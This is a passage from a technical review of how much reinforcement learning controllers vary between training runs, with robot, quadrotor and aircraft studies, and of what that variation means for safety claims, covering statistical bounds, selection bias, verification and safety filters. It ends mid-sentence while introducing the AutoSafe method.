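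Before learning anything, this controller performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It then reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. PPO and SAC also fluctuated widely early in training. Larger batches made PPO more stable, which is consistent with sampling noise contributing to the fluctuations. After training, PPO and SAC both came close to the MPC controller at balancing the pole, and PPO matched it on the quadrotor.

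When Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole, LQR and MPC lost less performance than PPO, though training PPO on poles of random length made it more robust. When they added random noise to the applied force, the classical controllers had no advantage over PPO or over RAP, a method that trains a policy against a population of simulated adversaries. RAP coped well with this noise but less well with a changed pole length, so training against one kind of disturbance did not protect against another.

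*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested PPO, SAC, RAP and RARL, which trains against a single adversary. The learning curves were averaged over ten training runs, and each method was tested in 25 episodes per disturbance level. PPO was the most robust overall, even though RAP and RARL are designed for robustness. It withstood a sudden, lasting force of up to about 5 newtons on the cart, considerably more than the others. Adding noise during training usually did not help and often made performance worse.

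The score in these tests can be misleading because it divides the total cost by the number of steps before failure. A controller that drops the pole quickly may therefore score better than one that balances it poorly for longer. Glossop notes that this sometimes favoured SAC. All test episodes also began from the same state, so they reveal little about how performance varies with the starting state. The tests did not include a classical controller.

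### When learning could beat model predictive control

The classical controllers in these comparisons depend on a usable model. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) cites a 2017 study of a cart and pendulum by Koryakovskiy and colleagues. In that study, model predictive control did better if engineers could remove the model's errors by measuring the system's parameters. If they could not, reinforcement learning did better once the errors passed a break-even point. A 2021 study of adaptive cruise control by Lin and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when the model's errors were small, and that reinforcement learning did better when they were large.

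Schulte and colleagues propose a way to predict the result without training a policy. Their test first simulates two MPC controllers under the same disturbances. One assumes that there are none, while the other knows them all in advance. The knowledge advantage is the average of

1 − (cost with knowledge) / (cost without knowledge)

If the two costs are 98 and 100, the advantage is 0.02, so even perfect knowledge of the disturbances would reduce the cost by only 2%, and MPC is good enough. If the advantage is large, the test checks whether the model's prediction errors depend on the state and action, because a learner cannot exploit errors that are purely random.

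On several benchmarks, the test reliably identified problems where reinforcement learning brought no measurable improvement, and it did so up to 21 times faster than training a policy. But it doesn't estimate how much results vary between runs, and an unlucky seed could easily cancel a possible gain of only a few percent.

### Tasks without an exact answer

Classical design has no exact solution for many of the tasks that attract people to reinforcement learning. A walking robot's equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. Planning through these changes is hard, and it is unclear what cost function would describe good walking. MPC can still work. In simulations Recht describes, it kept a humanoid upright despite a poor model, and its gaits looked better than those reinforcement learning typically produced at the time. But nobody can calculate the best possible gait to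 compare these gaits with.

When a controller receives camera images instead of the state, it has to infer the state. Recht notes that this can make the control problem exponentially harder, and that learning directly from pixels takes even more data than learning from measured states. In other cases, engineers have no usable model and have to learn one before they can solve a Riccati equation or run MPC.

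LQR also leaves out some failures of deep reinforcement learning. Its best controller is a small matrix, with nine entries for the three racks, whereas a neural-network policy can have thousands of parameters. A linear controller has no saturated output layer to block its gradient and no hidden features that can deteriorate during training. Policy gradient's difficulties on LQR therefore show the effects noise and instability can have on their own, but a method that succeeds on LQR could still fail in these other ways with a neural network.

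## Reports from robots, aircraft and other physical systems

Hardware studies tend to have few runs because a single run on a real robot arm may take three hours, whereas a computer can train many simulated controllers at once. In *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) write that learning on real robots is often unreliable and difficult. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of case studies, notes that research confined to simulation often ignores some of the challenges of real robots.

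Many teams train a controller in simulation and then move it to the machine. If it fails there, the cause may be an unlucky seed, an inaccurate simulator, or both.

### Repeated training on real robots

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 450 training runs on physical machines, which took over 950 hours. The robots were a UR5 industrial arm, a single Dynamixel motor and the Create 2, a wheeled robot related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The tasks included moving the arm's tip to random targets and docking the Create 2 at a charging station. The algorithms were TRPO, PPO, DDPG and soft Q-learning, a predecessor of SAC.

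For each algorithm, the researchers drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as batch size and network size, and ran each combination once on an arm task and once on a motor task. The results ranged from effective behaviour to no learning. The researchers then repeated four of the combinations with five different sets of initial weights. Changing the weights made less difference than changing the settings, with one exception for DDPG. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the settings, because the 30 runs also had different initial weights.

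The researchers trained each algorithm four or five times on most of the other tasks, using the best settings from the arm task. TRPO, PPO and soft Q-learning improved on every task they were trained on, while DDPG did poorly on all four arm and motor tasks. Simple scripted controllers did better overall, in some tasks by a large margin. The learned controllers were more competitive at docking, which is hard to script. Soft Q-learning explored so aggressively that it often overheated the Dynamixel motor and cut overnight experiments short.

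Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, repeated part of this study on another UR5. For both TRPO and PPO, they took the five best of the 30 combinations and trained ten times with each, using about 300 hours of robot time in total. The last column is an estimate from their confidence intervals.

| Algorithm and settings | Original single run | Average of ten new runs | Standard deviation between runs |
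|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO 1 | 159 | 136 | 14 |
| TRPO 2 | 139 | 140 | 20 |
| TRPO 3 | 131 | 112 | 35 |
| TRPO 4 | 123 | 98 | 8 |
| TRPO 5 | 123 | 107 | 19 |
| PPO 1 | 177 | 137 | 33 |
| PPO 2 | 150 | 87 | 46 |
| PPO 3 | 138 | 90 | 44 |
| PPO 4 (nine runs) | 137 | 119 | 17 |
| PPO 5 | 136 | 82 | 34 |

In nine of the ten rows, the new average is below the original score. The overall drop is 12% for TRPO and 30% for PPO. Selection alone would produce a drop, because the best five of 30 single runs ranked highly through luck as well as good settings, and repeating the settings does not repeat the luck. Differences in the code may also have contributed, since Lynnerup and colleagues could not obtain the original experiment code.

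They concluded that the original scores represent the range of performance poorly, because their tests put the probability of a match below 5% for nine of the ten scores. But the tests compared a single run with the distribution of ten-run averages, which is only about a third as wide as the distribution of single runs. All the original scores except the fourth TRPO score lie within about 1.6 standard deviations of the new average, so they look like ordinary runs, most of which did better than average by chance.

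The table also qualifies the finding that settings matter more than initial weights. The settings looked decisive because some of the 30 random combinations never learned. Among the five best combinations for PPO, the averages differ by up to 55 points, while the standard deviation between runs with identical settings reaches 46. Once a team has tuned its algorithm, the seed can matter about as much as the choice among the remaining settings.

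PPO 4 has nine runs because Lynnerup and colleagues excluded one as an outlier after it failed for an unknown reason. If it was a training failure, PPO failed in one of 50 runs, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The cause may instead have been a hardware fault. The arm's software lost its connection every four runs until the team began restarting the arm's controller after each run. In a separate test, they ran TRPO ten times with the same seed, and the last three runs drifted away from the first seven. Ten runs with one seed in the manufacturer's simulator stayed close together.

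Other robot studies found DDPG unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task* (2017) dropped it because training in simulation frequently stalled, and used only TRPO to prepare a controller for a Baxter robot. *Robotic Arm Control and Task Training through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found DDPG the most unstable of four algorithms on a simulated arm. However, the policies learned in that study worked on real hardware with almost no changes.

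### Training in an inaccurate simulator

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) built a physical version of the cart and pole. They used REINFORCE to train one controller in a detailed simulation and another in a linear model that leaves out friction. Both controllers balanced the pole in simulation. The one trained in the linear model also balanced it in the detailed simulation, although the cart went slightly past its 20-centimetre limit.

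They then turned off the exploration noise and tried each controller five times on the real cart. The controller from the linear model failed in three trials, after about 4, 5 and 30 seconds. In the other two, it kept the pole up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller from the detailed model balanced the pole and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

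Xu and Tran attribute the difference mainly to the missing friction. In the detailed simulation, they started both controllers from the same 80,979 states. The controller trained on the detailed model stabilized the system from 57% of them, and the other from 20%. The second controller's behaviour also depended more strongly on the cart's friction, which its training had left out.

This explanation is plausible, but there was only one controller per model. The five trials measure how one controller varies between episodes, and another seed might have produced a better controller from the linear model or a worse one from the detailed model. The good controller also recovered faster from taps in one direction than in the other. The equations of motion are the same in both directions, so this flaw may also be an accident of training.

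Domain randomization, a common remedy for simulator errors, varies masses, lengths and friction during training so that the controller learns to cope with many possible machines. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*, Kawachi (2025) credits the combination of reinforcement learning and domain randomization for successes such as small humanoid robots that learn to walk. These robots' motors have low gear ratios, so outside forces can turn them easily. For machines that are harder to simulate, Kawachi calls the approach closer to gambling than engineering, because getting a policy that transfers to the real machine depends on luck.

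Kawachi's own test used a two-wheeled balancing robot with a 110:1 gearbox. The training program contained the equations of motion and differentiated through them, so this was not a policy-gradient method and had no REINFORCE noise. Kawachi first balanced the robot with a simple proportional controller, whose force is a weighted sum of position, speed, tilt and tilting speed. Training then penalized the neural network whenever its average sensitivity to a measurement differed from the weight, or gain, that had worked for that measurement in the simple controller.

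Networks trained on randomized simulations reached almost the same training loss with and without this penalty. Both could balance the robot, but the network without the penalty kept oscillating about five times per second, which could not be predicted from the training loss. Its sensitivity to tilting speed had varied between about 1 and 4 during training, while the proportional controller had worked only with values from 1.3 up to a limit somewhere between 2 and 3.

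The penalized network settled about as quickly as a well-tuned proportional controller. Training remained sensitive to the seed, though Kawachi reports that a few reruns were enough to obtain a stable network. If it takes three runs on average to get a stable network, two thirds of all runs fail. Training was therefore undependable even though this method avoids the noise of estimating gradients from random returns.

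### From one flyable quadrotor controller to all of them

A quadrotor's attitude controller turns the pilot's commands for roll, pitch and yaw into signals for four motors, hundreds of times per second. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes Neuroflight, an earlier project by the same research group that trained such controllers with PPO in simulation. Out of dozens of controllers, only one kept the real drone controllable. The team had to test-fly candidates to find it, and this controller heated the motors so much that later tests had to be short.

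All the candidates were tested on the same real drone, so a mismatch between simulator and drone cannot by itself explain why only one flew. The candidates must have differed in how well they worked despite the mismatch. Different seeds may be the reason, though the settings may have differed too.

Mysore and colleagues blamed Neuroflight's reward, which added up five terms on very different scales and so let a controller make up for a poor score on one term with a high score on another. They replaced the sum with a geometric mean of three scores between 0 and 1, for accuracy, smoothness and thrust. If two scores are 1 and the third is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.67, but the geometric mean is 0.22. A controller that follows commands accurately but shakes the motors therefore cannot get a high reward.

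They also gave the network more measurements and trained it on continuously changing commands, which are more like a pilot's inputs than sudden steps are. They stopped training after about a million time steps because longer training improved performance in simulation but often made real flight worse.

Every controller trained this way could fly, without a search for a good seed or checkpoint. The table compares real flights and shows the spread for the new controllers.

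| Controller | Tracking error, degrees per second | Current, amperes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Best Neuroflight controller | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| New controllers | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 5.9 ± 3.1 |

The new controllers' perfect record is unlikely to be luck. If one controller in 24 was flyable before and nothing had really improved, the chance that even three new ones in a row would fly is about 1 in 14,000. But a perfect record in a small sample does not rule out occasional failures. Some controllers also had occasional glitches, such as a sudden roll or pitch when the pilot asked for a large change in yaw, although the pilot could recover quickly.

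The flights do not show which of the changes mattered most. Mysore and colleagues tested the reward change separately on four simulated tasks, with DDPG, PPO and SAC. Multiplying the reward terms reduced the spread between runs in 19 of 24 comparisons. In one of these, SAC on the Ant task, the spread fell from 226 to 39 because training failed consistently, and the average return dropped from 1,300 to −138.

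Other quadrotor projects had mixed results. According to Mysore and colleagues, a team led by Molchanov found that some PPO controllers flew stably while others oscillated visibly or could not take off. Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network that stabilized a real quadrotor after someone threw it into the air upside down at 5 metres per second. Hwangbo's team used a learning algorithm designed to be cautious and stable, and Mysore and colleagues note that the team also added a conventional controller during training. The throw shows how capable one learned controller can be, but it doesn't measure how often training produces one like it.

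### Jerky actuation

Learned controllers often switch their motors rapidly back and forth. This wastes power, overheats motors and can break hardware, but it may barely affect a reward based only on accuracy. Two controllers with the same return can therefore behave very differently on a real machine.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the problem occurs even with simple physics. In their simplest example, each action moves the system by the chosen amount, so the best action equals the remaining distance to the goal. The algorithms instead learned to take large actions in one direction or the other and oscillated around the goal.

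Their remedy, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ + λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̃ₜ)‖

Here π(s) is the action in state s, and s̃ₜ is the state with a little random noise added. The first penalty discourages sudden changes in action from one time step to the next. The second discourages different actions in nearly identical states, which would turn sensor noise into motor noise. The weights λ_T and λ_S set their strength. Both penalties depend only on the policy's output, so the critic does not have to learn about smoothness from the reward.

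They trained 11 controllers for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated tasks, with and without the penalties. The table shows some of the jerkiness results, measured by weighting each frequency in the motor signal by its strength. Lower values mean a smoother signal.

| Task and algorithm | Without CAPS | With CAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 43.9 ± 30.9 | 5.9 ± 1.5 |
| Pendulum, PPO | 9.3 ± 5.5 | 8.1 ± 2.1 |
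| Ant, TD3 | 9.1 ± 1.9 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| Ant, PPO | 6.1 ± 1.2 | 1.6 ± 0.3 |

Without CAPS, TD3 controllers for the pendulum varied greatly in jerkiness. Their returns varied much less (−153 ± 9), so comparing returns would have missed most of this difference between runs. CAPS lowered the average jerkiness in all 16 combinations but reduced the spread between runs in only nine. It sometimes lowered returns slightly because smoother controllers reached their goals more slowly.

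On the real drone, CAPS consistently produced flyable controllers with a simple reward that had previously failed to do so. These controllers used almost 80% less power than the Neuroflight controller. Mysore and colleagues had also tried filtering the motor signals, a standard method in classical control, but filters worked inconsistently with neural networks.

Other projects have since adopted smoothness penalties. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) uses both kinds and adds a penalty on the size of the actions, again because policies often produce rapid motor oscillations when moved from simulation to a real drone.

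### Aircraft and spacecraft

In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022), Dally and van Kampen used SAC to develop a jet controller that can withstand several kinds of unexpected failure. They worked with a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation, partly to prepare for test flights on a research aircraft. In *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025), Homola, Li and van Kampen say that the earlier study, which van Kampen also worked on, reported results only from SAC runs that had converged.

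Reporting only the runs that converged can hide how often training fails. If three runs out of ten converge and a paper averages only those three, the result describes a good controller but omits the 70% failure rate. Homola and colleagues therefore included every run when they compared SAC with versions that use a distributional critic.

Their new algorithm replaces the usual value of an action, Q, with

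Q + μσ

where σ is the predicted standard deviation of the return. A negative μ makes the policy avoid actions with uncertain outcomes, and a positive μ makes it seek them out. The program starts with μ at −1 or +1 and reduces it to zero over 125 episodes. In each 30-second episode, the simulated aircraft had to follow changing pitch and roll commands, and leaving the permitted range of altitude or attitude ended the episode with a large penalty. The table shows the average return after 100 episodes, its standard deviation, and when the aircraft stopped breaking these limits.

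| Algorithm | Return after 100 episodes | Episodes until crash-free flight |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | −1,926 ± 676 | 250 |
| Distributional SAC, μ = 0 | −626 ± 254 | not stated |
| Distributional SAC, μ starts at +1 | −1,528 ± 999 | about 125 |
| Distributional SAC, μ starts at −1 | −399 ± 89 | about 25 |

Avoiding uncertain actions early in training gave better and more consistent results. The predicted spread σ describes the returns that may follow one action, not the differences between training runs, but acting on it seems to have helped with both. This may be because a cautious aircraft stays within its limits longer and so collects more useful data per episode. By the end of training, the cautious version's advantage over ordinary distributional SAC was no longer statistically significant. SAC's final return was still more than four times as negative as ordinary distributional SAC's.

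Homola and colleagues also used CAPS, because oscillating commands can overheat and damage an aircraft's actuators. They ran their comparison entirely in simulation, with simple actuator models and ideal sensors during training.

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also looks beyond average returns, because one rare failed spacecraft operation can outweigh many routine returns. Its planner learns the distribution of mission returns and subtracts a penalty for their variance when choosing actions. It uses QR-DQN, a value-based method with no policy gradient. The penalty addresses variation between episodes, not between training runs.

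### Spending a limited number of trials

Hardware trials are expensive, so it matters whether a team uses them on one controller or several. Suppose a team can afford ten flights. If it flies one controller ten times, the variance of the average score is the full run-to-run variance plus a tenth of the episode-to-episode variance. If it trains ten controllers and flies each once, averaging divides both variances by ten. Training ten controllers is therefore better for judging the training method, while repeated flights are better for judging a particular controller that the team intends to use.

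Separating the effects of seeds and simulators requires several controllers from each simulator. Testing ten controllers from each of the two models on the real cart and pole, with five 40-second trials per controller, would take 100 trials and a little over an hour of running time. If nearly all the controllers from the linear model failed and nearly all those from the other model succeeded, the model would be the main cause of the difference. If both groups contained good and bad controllers, the seed would matter too.

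## What variable training means for a safety claim

Someone who has to show that a learned controller is safe could object that most of this evidence is irrelevant, because only one controller goes into the machine. If tests show that this controller works, it doesn't matter how many other seeds would have produced a bad one.

A safety claim about a trained controller can ignore variation between training runs, and consider only variation between episodes, if three conditions hold. The controller must stay fixed after testing. The test episodes must cover the same starting states, disturbances and machines as real use, in the same proportions. And there must be enough episodes to support the claimed failure rate. Each condition is hard to meet in practice, and teams that train several controllers and keep the best one create a further problem.

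### How many trials a failure rate takes

The earlier formula for failed training runs also applies to the test episodes of a single controller. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 trials can support a bound no lower than 1%, and a single failure among them raises it to about 1.6%.

Aviation requires much lower rates. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for large airplanes such as airliners, sets a maximum rate for each class of failure. The last two columns apply the 3/n rule to those limits.

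| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One airplane flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major: significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous: greatly reduced margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

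The limits are order-of-magnitude figures. For the two strictest, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, which for catastrophic failures is still on the order of one per billion hours.

Simulation doesn't make up for the shortage of test hours. The simulator that Tomilin and colleagues built for simple robots runs at up to a million steps per second. At that speed, with 50 steps per simulated second, simulating three billion hours would take 17 years. The result would also depend on how accurately the simulator models events that happen once in a billion hours.

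Engineers normally reach such figures by combining the failure rates of a system's parts, not by testing the whole system. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. It generally considers numbers alone insufficient and expects the analysis to consider design errors as well as broken components. A policy that acts badly in some rare state has a design error. Every copy of the network shares that error, so three copies on three computers would make the same mistake at once. Networks trained with different seeds might not share it, but they learned from the same simulator and reward, so an engineer can't assume that they fail independently.

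### Picking the best of several runs

Suppose a team trains ten controllers, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each one in 50 episodes. A typical controller fails five times, but the luckiest of the ten fails twice on average. If the team selects that controller and reports its test result, the reported failure rate will be about 4% instead of 10%.

If the controllers really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true failure rates and s the standard deviation of the test noise. If both are roughly normal, the best guess for a controller's true rate is

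average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (measured rate − average)

In the driving tests by Tetteh and Fleming, the best of ten controllers had a measured catastrophe rate of 14%, compared with an average of 31.6%. With τ at about 11 percentage points and s at about 6, the best guess for its true rate is 18%. Choosing it was still sensible, because 18% is much lower than the average.

Selection also weakens the 3/n rule. A controller that fails in 1% of episodes has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a team tests ten such controllers and deploys any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Retraining until a controller passes has the same effect, even if the team never compares two controllers.

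The simplest fix is to choose the winner first and then give it 300 new trials. The team can instead test every candidate about 530 times, which keeps the chance of a wrong acceptance at 5% across all ten. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns of a related problem in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. If developers change the data or the training settings because of poor test results, they may need a new, independent test set.

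### Equal scores, different behaviour

Tests cover a limited range of conditions, and controllers that score equally well within that range can behave differently outside it. Suppose two networks learn to balance poles between 0.4 and 0.6 metres long, and both reach the maximum score. Neither was trained on a 1-metre pole, so how each handles one depends on how it extrapolates, which can vary with its initial weights and the order of its training data. Differences between seeds that were not visible in the test scores may then appear in use.

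*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble in new conditions. When a controller has trained in only a limited number of conditions, new ones act like hidden information, even if it can measure the whole state. Many possible environments are consistent with its training, and its measurements don't identify which one it is in.

Kawachi's two balancing networks and the SAC policies that Rahn and colleagues compared also had similar scores but behaved differently. These cases are only suggestive, because neither study matched controllers by test score and then compared them under new conditions.

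A team with several equally good controllers can look for this problem by comparing their actions in unusual states. Strong disagreement suggests that training did not determine the right action. Agreement is weaker evidence that the action is right, since all the controllers may have learned the same error from the same simulator.

### Retraining and learning on the machine

Test results apply only to the network weights that were tested. If the manufacturer fits a new motor and retrains the controller, the new controller can differ from the old one as much as separate training runs differ from each other. Reusing the old random seed doesn't prevent this, because the new motor changes the states and rewards from the start of training. The earlier tests are therefore weak evidence about the new controller unless the training procedure is dependable.

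Showing that a training procedure is dependable takes many training runs. Ten controllers with 300 failure-free trials each provide weaker evidence about the procedure than 3,000 independent trials would. If one run in 20 produced a controller that always failed, ten runs would include no such controller 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of future controllers would pass a test, a team would need 59 independent runs whose controllers all pass. Run-to-run variation bears most directly on a safety claim because, if it is small, evidence about the training procedure can also support a claim about the next controller.

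A controller that keeps learning while in use changes with every update. If each update had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse in 1,000 updates would be 63%. Rahn and colleagues measured much higher rates of sudden loss at their most fragile checkpoints.

### Updates that should not lower performance

Papini and colleagues designed a version of REINFORCE, called Safe Policy Gradient, for learning on a real machine. It aims to ensure that no update makes the policy worse on average. Their argument starts from a limit L on how sharply the expected return can curve. For a step of size α along the estimated gradient ĝ,

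J(θ + αĝ) ≥ J(θ) + α ∇J(θ)·ĝ − (α²L/2) ‖ĝ‖²

The program keeps collecting episodes until, with high probability, the error in ĝ is at most half the length of ĝ. When this bound holds, ∇J(θ)·ĝ is at least ‖ĝ‖²/2, and an update with α = 1/(2L) raises the expected return by at least ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). The program can keep the total failure probability for the whole run below a chosen value by allowing a smaller failure probability at each successive update.

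The number of episodes the guarantee requires grows as 1/‖ĝ‖², so it quadruples whenever the gradient halves. It is therefore highest near an optimum, where the noise-to-signal ratio is also highest. It is large elsewhere too, because the error bounds are worst-case. For a one-parameter policy with ten-step episodes, γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's bound for the usual estimator implies that a single update at 95% confidence needs about 4 million episodes when the gradient has length 1.

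In a one-dimensional LQR problem with five runs, performance rose steadily, as the theory predicts. On the cart and pole, Papini and colleagues used a weaker rule that performance may not fall below a set share of its best level so far, such as 90%. Performance stayed above that limit in the run they plotted against it. But ordinary updates with a fixed batch of 100 episodes and the same small step size showed no significant drops either, so this experiment doesn't show that the safeguard was necessary. They describe their contribution as mostly theoretical and the settings as over-conservative, and they leave methods with a critic and neural networks that learn their own features to future work.

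If the guarantee holds and every run starts from the same safe policy, no run should end with a lower average return than that policy. This removes the worst outcomes from the spread, although runs can still improve by different amounts. But because the guarantee is about average return, it covers safety only if the reward accounts for every danger, and even then a policy with a higher average can cause rare accidents.

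### Tests that can reject a policy

Another approach lets training vary but tests the resulting policy statistically before use. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm for which the user chooses a minimum performance and a probability δ. The algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. It can meet this bound even if training often goes wrong, because it returns nothing when the evidence is too weak. Bad seeds then waste time, but far fewer of them lead to a bad controller in use. If the procedure is repeated until it returns a policy, each attempt carries its own risk of up to δ, so a team that plans several attempts has to divide δ among them to keep the total risk within δ.

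*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) extends probabilistic guarantees to environments not available in training. This matters to a manufacturer who has 100 motors on the test bench and will ship 10,000. The new environments must come from the same distribution as the training ones, so the guarantee covers normal differences between motors from one production line but not a new supplier's motors.

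A basic calculation shows what such a guarantee costs. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a team tests a finished controller on n randomly chosen motors that it did not use in training, then with 95% confidence the true average is at least

measured average − √(3/(2n))

With 100 motors, a measured average of 0.90 supports a claim of about 0.78. Running more episodes on the same motors makes each score more precise but doesn't change the margin in this formula, which depends on the number of motors.

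### Choosing among algorithms and staying near a baseline

Microsoft Research's 2019 post *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways of coping with seeds that give very different results. One is to train several algorithms side by side. At the start of each episode, a selector picks one based on past performance, and all of them can learn from the resulting data. In a simulated negotiation with one fixed policy and one learner, the selector's performance approached that of whichever was better at the time. On the Atari game Q*bert, a selector choosing among several network designs finished with a higher score than any single design. The selector has to try poor policies to find out that they are poor, which is acceptable in a game but not on an aircraft. It also relies on noisy returns, so the winner's recorded score tends to be too high.

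The second method, SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping), starts from data from an existing controller. It changes the controller's behaviour only where the data are sufficient and copies the old behaviour everywhere else. To measure reliability, the researchers repeated data collection and training many times and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. In a grid world with 25 states, variants of SPIBB did best on this measure by a wide margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old controller on average but was unreliable.

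The average of the worst 1% of runs captures the failures that matter for safety, but 1,000 runs provide only ten such cases. Doing that many runs is practical in a grid world but usually not on a robot. SPIBB also needs a baseline that is already acceptable, and its formal proofs cover only problems with a finite number of states and actions. The researchers report good results with neural networks on a larger continuous navigation task, which the proofs don't cover.

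### Training for reliability

Risk-sensitive methods change what training maximizes. *Proximal Reliability Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Patwardhan and Wang, 2019) modifies PPO to maximize the probability that the reward at each step exceeds a threshold while masses, lengths, sensor readings and forces vary at random. To save data, the method calculates these probabilities with a neural network trained to model the dynamics.

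The tests used an inverted pendulum and a cart and pole. In the second task, the reward is 1 while the pole is up and 0 after it falls, so the probability of exceeding a threshold between 0 and 1 equals the average reward. Training with the new objective is therefore almost the same as ordinary training on randomly varied machines, and good results on that task are not evidence that the threshold helps.

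These objectives target variation between episodes or machines. They can also make training runs more similar, as they seem to have done for Homola and colleagues' cautious flight controllers, but they don't guarantee it. Estimates of these objectives depend on rare bad outcomes, which a small batch may not contain.

### Proving properties of one network

Formal verification could make a safety claim independent of how the network was trained. If a verifier proves that a particular network never pushes the cart toward the end of the track when the cart is already near that end, the proof holds whichever seed produced the network.

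One technique translates the network into a set of equations and inequalities. In many networks, each hidden unit outputs either its input or zero, and a yes-or-no variable can represent which. An optimizer then searches a region of states for one where the network's action breaks the rule. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds throughout the region. The search is difficult because these variables can have so many combinations of values. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 128 yes-or-no variables and therefore up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, though many can't occur within a small region.

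In March 2024, EASA called formal methods promising for showing robustness but said they appeared limited to local evaluations, meaning checks around particular inputs. It suggested using them to find inputs that cause errors, which developers can add to the training data. However, retraining produces a new network, and any earlier proof applies only to the old one.

A proof about single actions also isn't enough to show that a machine is safe. Whether the cart stops in time depends on its mass and friction, so a proof about its motion needs a model of the cart as well as the network.

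### Filters that override the network

A safety filter lets the network act until it gets into danger, then takes over. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter's three parts: a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback controller, and a rule for switching between the network and the fallback.

A filter can guarantee a limit on a machine's deviation, whatever the network does and whichever seed produced it. For example, suppose the deviation x follows x′ = 1.1x + a, where the force a must lie between −1 and 1. Full opposing force can bring back any deviation smaller than 10. The filter lets the network act while x is between −8 and 8, and applies full opposing force outside that range. Even if the network pushes the wrong way as hard as it can at x = 8, the next state is 9.8, and full opposing force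 can still bring it back, so the deviation never reaches 10.

The guarantee depends on the factor being 1.1. If it is really 1.2, full force can bring back only deviations smaller than 5. At x = 8, the fallback would take the machine to 8.6, and the deviation would keep growing. With a filter, the safety claim therefore requires evidence about the model, the monitor and the fallback rather than the network. These three are usually much simpler than the network and don't change from seed to seed.

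Simplex, the filter in the table below, works similarly with several state variables. Its monitor computes 1 − sᵀPs, which is positive inside an ellipsoid around the target state. Engineers choose the matrix P and a linear fallback a = F s so that, according to their model, the fallback keeps the state inside the ellipsoid. Cao and colleagues trained SAC with and without Simplex, using five seeds per task, and also tested their own method, AutoSafe. The table shows the average return and its standard deviation, with the average number of safety violations in parentheses.

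| Task | SAC alone | SAC with Simplex | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479 ± 2 (74) | 385 ± 128 (0) | 478 ± 3 (0) |
| Insulin dosing | −155 ± 12 (24) | −124 ± 4 (0) | −131 ± 4 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 ± 0.9 (2,437) | 18 ± 11 (50) | 741 ± 27 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 602 ± 331 (1,896) | 1,881 ± 462 (0.2) | 2,015 ± 758 (0) |

Simplex eliminated violations on the first two tasks and nearly eliminated them on the fourth. Since a filter whose assumptions hold allows no violations, at least one assumption must have failed on the quadrotor and the four-legged robot. Another common type of filter, which uses a control barrier function to adjust each action until it meets a safety condition, allowed violations on all four tasks.

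Training with a filter can widen or narrow the spread between seeds. On the cart-pole task, Simplex made the standard deviation about 50 times as large. On insulin dosing, it cut the standard deviation to a third, but with five seeds even a threefold difference is only borderline statistically significant.

Cao and colleagues explain that abrupt overrides can disrupt learning because the action no longer depends on the network while the fallback is in control. The network therefore gets little information about how to avoid the next override. Different unsafe proposals also lead to the same outcome, so the critic can't learn which was worse. In a separate cart-pole experiment, the fallback steered the cart to the centre, but the network had to reach a point 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. With abrupt switching, the rate of overrides stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors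 rose sharply.

AutoSafe instead blends the two actions:

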